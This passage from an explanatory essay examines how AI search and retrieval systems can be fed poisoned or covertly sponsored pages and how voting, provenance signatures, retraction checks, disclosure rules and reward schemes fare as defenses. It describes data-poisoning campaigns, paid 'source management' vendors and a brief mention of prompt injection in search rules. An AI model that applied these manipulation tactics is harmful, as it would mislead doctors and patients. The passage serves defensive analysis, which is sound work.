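K is the number of pages, n is the number in each combination, and C is the number of possible combinations. Ten pages make 45 pairs. If two pages are bad, 28 pairs are clean, which is a majority. If three are bad, only 21 pairs are clean, so the method can lose its guarantee even though 70% of the pages are good. On one dataset with a fifth of the retrieved texts poisoned, attacks succeeded 1% of the time and accuracy was 71%.

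### Ten pages, one campaign

All of these guarantees hold only if the number of bad pages stays within a limit. Whether that limit is realistic depends on how the pages became bad.

Suppose each of ten retrieved pages has a 20% chance of being seeded, independently of the others. On average two are seeded. The chance that at least five are, which is enough to remove any guarantee from a simple vote, is

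Σ C(10, i) × 0.2ⁱ × 0.8¹⁰⁻ⁱ for i = 5 to 10, or about 3.3%

Now suppose one campaign controls either all ten pages or none, with a 20% chance of controlling them. The average is still two, but the chance that at least five are seeded is 20%, about six times as high. Retrieving more pages lowers the risk when the pages are independent or come in pairs, but not when one campaign is behind them all:

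| | At least half seeded, 10 pages | At least half seeded, 20 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Every page independent | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| Pages in pairs, with one publisher behind each pair | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| One campaign behind all pages or none | 20% | 20% |

Real campaigns fall between these rows. The $14 vendor put 13 posts on five sites, which could look like five sources to a system that counts websites. Sources can also lack independence without any campaign, like the 68 articles that repeated the false claim about Study 329. Pooling clinical trials that share a bias has the same weakness.

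*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) tested what happens when many reports rest on the same evidence, using a small language model reading synthetic documents. As the number of such reports grew, a method that counted every report became more confident without becoming comparably more accurate. A method that tracked where each report's evidence came from stayed well calibrated, meaning its confidence roughly matched its accuracy. Merging reports that look alike was not a reliable substitute, since reports on the same evidence can differ in wording and independent ones can resemble each other.

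Several AI systems do not give independent answers if they all read the same pages. In *TriShieldRAG* (2026), three models from three companies received only poisoned passages. Their agreement score was 0.96, and they were wrong 99% of the time. A doctor who checks one AI search service against another may likewise get the same wrong answer from both if they retrieved the same article on drug C.

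### Questions that a vote can't settle

Voting also works only if most of the pages that address the question are honest, which is rarely the case in a data void. Suppose the maker of drug C coins the term "overnight kidney strain" and publishes the only pages about it. The model answers "I don't know" for each of the honest pages, and RobustRAG leaves those answers out of the count, so the company's pages determine the final answer. A system could refuse to answer unless several independent publishers covered the subject, but it would then also withhold true information that only one source had reported.

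Voting also requires comparable answers. It works well for a glove price, because three websites that collected supplier A's price separately would outvote one that supplier B had paid to misstate it. Recommendations are harder to vote on because honest experts may disagree. Nine honest pages comparing four blood-pressure drugs might split four for A, three for C and two for B, and a single seeded page favoring C would then produce a tie. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds no consistent majority on such questions and falls back on the highest-ranked pages. They suggest that a system could present each view separately, which would at least show the doctor that the sources disagree.

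Some questions can't be answered from any single page. If one trial compares drug A with drug B and another compares B with C, a reader needs both to rank all three. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into simpler ones and voting on each. But one of those simpler questions, "Does drug C lower blood pressure?", is also the one the company would choose. If ten honest pages all summarize the trial against a placebo and none mentions the unfavorable trial against drug A, the vote will be unanimous for drug C.

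## Provenance, disclosure and rules on sponsored content

*Provenance* is a record of who made a document, who paid for it and how it changed. It might reveal that the maker of drug C paid for the trial comparing the drug with a placebo, which a vote among ten honest pages summarizing that trial could not. An AI system could extend the record by noting which document each sentence of its answer came from.

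A complete record of a ghostwritten review of drug C would name both the hired writer and the professor who signed it, and would include the maker's payment and every draft. DesignWrite's files on Wyeth's hormone papers contained most of this information, but readers saw them only after a court unsealed them.

A record of funders would also strengthen the voting defenses. If one company funded six of ten retrieved pages, software could count them as a single vote. But this works only if somebody recorded the payments truthfully.

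### What a signature proves

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, publishes an open standard for signing images, video, audio and documents. Suppose a communications firm signs its review of drug C:

1. The firm's software records statements about the file, such as when someone created it, what edits followed and whether an AI tool produced any of it.
2. It calculates a *hash*, a number computed from the file's contents. One common method has 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, or about 10⁷⁷, so a changed comma will in practice always produce a different one.
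3. It bundles the statements and the hash into a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. Only the holder of that key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with a matching public key.
4. It embeds the manifest in the file. It may also add an invisible watermark, so that others can find a stored copy of the manifest if someone strips it out.
5. A reader's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers.

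The signature normally comes from the company that made the software, according to Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft extension to the standard. The extension lets a named person add proof of who they are and a statement of their role. A valid signature on the ghostwritten review would therefore settle some questions and leave others open:

| Question | What a valid signature shows |
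|---|---|
| Did anyone alter the file after signing? | No one did |
| Who signed it? | Usually the software's maker |
| Who claims to be the author? | Only what an optional identity statement contains |
| Who drafted the text? | Nothing reliable, since the professor can paste in someone else's draft |
| Who paid? | Only what someone chose to enter |
| Are the results true and complete? | Nothing |

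The professor could attach a genuine credential and claim to be the author, and every check would pass. C2PA acknowledges that provenance alone can't establish whether content is accurate.

Signing should help more against impersonation. If the magazine Le Point signed all its videos, software could at least detect that the fake video behind Meta AI's story about Ukrainian soldiers lacked the magazine's signature. But a missing signature is generally weak evidence of fakery, because signing is optional and anyone can remove the data. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust unsigned media.

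### Following a claim to its source

AI search copies passages out of documents, but the hash covers the whole file, so a passage in the model's context has no signature of its own. The software would have to check the file first, then store the result with each passage, along with the publisher, the date and any declared funder. CaMeL already attaches tags like these to values, but it uses them to decide which actions to allow.

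The model can then cite a passage number after each claim, and a second model can check whether the passage supports it. This check is necessary because citations can be wrong. In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang examined four AI search services and found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. Current systems may do much better, but even an accurate citation leads only to the page about drug C, not to the trial that the page omits.

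Some web pages already carry machine-readable sponsorship labels. Google requires sites to mark paid links as "sponsored" or "nofollow" so that the links don't improve the advertiser's search ranking. The label covers only the link, not the paragraph around it, and software that extracts plain text will usually discard it. An AI system could keep the label and pass it to the model, but that might not be enough. Mount Sinai's *Drug Ads Can Influence AI Treatment Recommendations, Study Finds* (2026) reports that advertisements swayed many models even though they were labeled. It would be safer for the software to act on the label, for example by withholding sponsored passages from the model when it answers treatment questions.

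### Retracted papers

Checking for retractions should be the easiest kind of source tracking, because journals publish the notices. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. For each paper, the researchers asked the tools for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether the journal had retracted it and why.

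| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct | Papers that appeared in overviews or lists without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The last three tools, which are built for research, did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that these tools rely on databases that are slow to record retractions. The right-hand column is closer to ordinary use, since few people ask whether a paper is retracted. But a tool that never found the paper also counts as avoiding an error, so the research tools may have included more retracted papers partly because they search the literature more thoroughly.

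*AI misuse of retracted literature* (2025) asked three models 93 questions about retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek based one. But ChatGPT was the best at identifying the paper behind each question, so DeepSeek's low count may reflect poor recall more than caution.

Models need to look up whether a paper has been retracted because their memory of retractions is unreliable. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers, all retracted before October 2023. The models recognized between 12% and 18% of them as retracted. They wrongly called sound papers retracted in only 55 of about 49,000 answers, but a model that called every paper sound would never make that mistake.

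Chatbots also struggle to identify retracted papers in a reference list. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots on 132 publications, 50 of them retracted papers by the starch researcher Joachim Boldt. The chatbots gave different answers to the same prompt.

Better data seems to solve much of this problem. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay found that the research tool Undermind could flag a retracted paper only when the tool's records had "RETRACTED" in the title. Deep-research agents from OpenAI and Google found the retraction notice on the open web. A developer could therefore have ordinary software look up every paper in a retraction database before the model receives it. This check would still not flag Study 329, because its journal has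 not retracted it.

### What disclosure achieved in medicine

Trial registration is probably medicine's most successful disclosure measure. When researchers register a trial, they publicly state its main outcome in advance, so readers can notice if the published paper substitutes another. Since 2005, leading journals have refused to publish a trial unless researchers registered it before enrolling patients.

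Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) compared large heart trials funded by the US government. Before 2000, when the public registry opened, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 afterward. Better standard care may explain part of the drop, since it leaves new treatments less room to improve results. These were not company trials, but reporting of company-sponsored antidepressant trials also became more honest after registration rules took effect.

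Trial registration is less effective when nobody enforces the other rules. US law also requires many trials to post their results within a year of finishing, but Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) found that only 41% of 4,209 trials met the deadline. Companies complied more often than universities.

Public payment records seem to have had less effect. The Physician Payments Sunshine Act created the Open Payments database, which has been very useful to researchers, but few patients use it. In a national survey by Genevieve Pham-Kanter, Michelle Mello and colleagues (2017), 12% of adults knew that such records were public, and 5% knew whether their own doctor had received payments. An earlier study found that state disclosure laws in Maine and West Virginia had little or no effect on whether doctors switched patients from brand-name drugs to generics.

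Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar closely suggested a figure to them. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average, and those who earned more when the estimate was high suggested about $20. When advisers had to disclose that they earned more from high estimates, they suggested about $24.

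The people receiving the advice discounted it after the disclosure, but by too little. Their estimates of the jar's value averaged about $14 with honest advisers, $17 with undisclosed bias and $18 with disclosed bias. Cain and colleagues think that advisers exaggerated to offset the expected discount, and perhaps felt freer to mislead people they had warned. Estimating the value of a jar of coins is very different from prescribing a drug, and concern for their reputation may restrain doctors from behaving this way. Still, the experiment shows why a label on a document does not guarantee that readers will correct for its bias by the right amount.

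Doctors discount industry-sponsored research when they notice the sponsor. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent internists summaries of trials of invented drugs, varying both the quality of the trial and the declared funder. Among the 269 who replied, the odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when the declared funder was industry as when it was the US National Institutes of Health. The discount was similar for strong and weak trials, so disclosure made doctors more skeptical without helping them tell good sponsored research from bad.

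The doctors in that study read short summaries that prominently stated the funding. Leslie John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) found that conflict statements had no detectable effect in real peer review. For nearly 1,500 manuscripts at an emergency medicine journal, they randomly gave reviewers the authors' conflict statements or withheld them, and the two groups rated the papers about equally.

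Outright restrictions have a better record than disclosure, as some teaching hospitals found when they limited sales visits. Restricting sponsored content reduces an AI system's exposure to it, whereas labeling can only reduce its influence, and only if the model or the reader corrects for it properly. Most restrictions still require disclosure, because nobody can exclude sponsored pages without knowing which ones they are.

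### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. By October 21, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Users on the Free and Go plans see labeled advertisements below the answer.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* states that advertisements run on separate systems and don't influence answers. ChatGPT can't see an advertisement unless the user selects "Ask ChatGPT" on it. This design avoids the situation that the Mount Sinai researchers tested, except when a user shares an advertisement this way.

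OpenAI has loosened its rules on ads near health topics in ChatGPT. Its launch announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), ruled them out. In April, OpenAI lifted its blanket block on ads in conversations involving medical advice. Its *Ad policies*, updated on November 20, 2026, still excludes ads from conversations about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend. A doctor's question about a patient does not clearly fall under that exclusion.

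The maker of drug C could not advertise the drug through OpenAI. OpenAI approves US health advertisers case by case in nine categories, which include supplements, dental services and medical tests but not prescription drugs. Disease awareness campaigns are one of the nine, so the company might be able to pay for a message about kidney disease and high blood pressure that never names its drug.

Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the firm SE Ranking found advertisements on 28.7% of its commercial healthcare prompts in July. The firm did not publish the prompts, so the figure does not show that OpenAI broke its own rules.

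These policies cover only space that advertisers buy from OpenAI, not an unlabeled page about drug C that ChatGPT finds through a web search. A company that can't buy a labeled advertisement has somewhat more reason to pay for the unlabeled page.

### Rules on covert promotion

Google may rank a site lower or remove it from search results for trying to manipulate its AI answers. Its rules also forbid *cloaking*, which means showing a search engine different content from what human visitors see. Microsoft rewrote its rules for Bing in early 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, the section on stuffing pages with keywords now also covers language designed to trigger AI citations, and prompt injection has its own section. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)*, sites that break Bing's rules risk demotion or removal.

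Both companies can act without going to court, but they can remove a page only from their own results.

US rules require drug companies to present a drug's risks along with its benefits, both on their own promotional pages and in promotion they pay others to publish. But the duty applies to the page, so an AI system might copy the benefits into its answer and leave out the risks even when the company has followed the rules.

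The US Federal Trade Commission polices most other advertising. It requires people who endorse a product to disclose payment, and a rule in force since October 2024 bans fake reviews. The rule also forbids businesses from presenting review sites they control as independent. The supplier that secretly paid a price-comparison site to overstate a competitor's glove price would probably violate the general ban on deceptive practices. Regulators did not write these rules with AI readers in mind, so it is less clear how they apply when a page misleads an agent and no consumer sees it.

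On March 15, 2026, reporters exposed firms that fed AI systems invented reviews and experts, and showed AI platforms recommending a smart bracelet that did not exist. China's internet regulator has since made "AI data poisoning" a priority in an enforcement campaign, according to the Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026). Chinese laws already prohibit false advertising, ads that people can't recognize as ads, and unfair competition.

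The newspaper found the trade still running in June, with vendors now selling services such as "source management". The practice is hard to prove. Lian Yunbo, of a Chinese government-affiliated research academy, told the paper that each article may look like ordinary publicity and that the pattern appears only across many of them. An AI answer may also have changed by the time an investigator tries to reproduce it.

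Platforms in China also grade sources. An official of the China Advertising Association said DeepSeek treats government sites, registered brand sites and central state media as core sources, and unlicensed personal accounts as high-risk. This fits the Fudan experiments, in which DeepSeek never cited the planted articles. But grading makes space on trusted sites more valuable, and one vendor told the newspaper that it pays news websites because models give them more weight. Some journalists and academics want the government to issue a whitelist of sources. That could reduce commercial spam, but it would give the state, which is often an interested party, more control over the answers.

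### Paying publishers to add facts

Like GEO Defender, rules against writing for AI systems can catch a hospital that improves its page by adding dosages, trial results and a clear summary. This is a drawback, because those additions help patients as well as AI systems. Chinese marketers call such honest optimization "white-hat GEO".

Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, released in August, propose rewarding the useful part of GEO. They first simulated five rounds in which a publisher kept rewriting product pages while the AI platform warned its model about manipulation. The pages got worse as unsupported claims accumulated. Their alternative, called VCR, compares each page with its previous version and adjusts a suspicion score:

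new suspicion = old suspicion − λ × min(cap, credit per fact × n)

Here n is the number of facts that the earlier version supports and the rewrite makes more prominent, and λ sets the strength of the reward. In their example, an earbud page gains credit for its battery life, sweat resistance and weight, but none for the phrase "industry-leading". If λ is 1, each fact earns 0.1 and the cap is 0.5, then a page with three such facts drops from a suspicion score of 0.6 to 0.3. The platform then places less suspicious pages earlier in the model's context, without removing any.

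Xu and colleagues judge the method mainly by a "Net" score, which adds the share of the rewriter's visibility that the defense removes to the page's overall gain or loss. On shopping questions, VCR scored 16.6 and the best of three simpler defenses scored 0.7. The score is misleading, though. Let a be the rewritten page's visibility without a defense and d its visibility with one, both as multiples of the original page's visibility. Then

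Net = (1 − d/a) + (d − 1) = d × (1 − 1/a)

For any rewrite that gains visibility, this is highest when the defense removes nothing. VCR's figures imply that a is about 1.19 and d about 1.02. With no defense, the same rewrites would have scored about 19.

The direct quality ratings are more informative and show a small improvement. A grading model gave pages written under VCR an average of 0.760 out of 1, compared with 0.741 for the best alternative, and gave the resulting answers 0.520, compared with 0.515. Publishers who knew the rule and tried to exploit it reduced VCR's advantage but did not eliminate it. These results come from simulations with small models and five pages per question. A new page can't earn credit under VCR because it has no earlier version to compare it with.

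VCR also checks a page only against its original version. Xu and colleagues chose this because when they accepted outside pages as support for new claims, attackers created pages to support their fabrications, and more fabrications went undetected. But a false claim in the original page can earn credit when a rewrite makes it more prominent. The maker of drug C could earn credit honestly by moving the results of its placebo trial to the top of the page, and would lose no credit for leaving out the trial against drug A.
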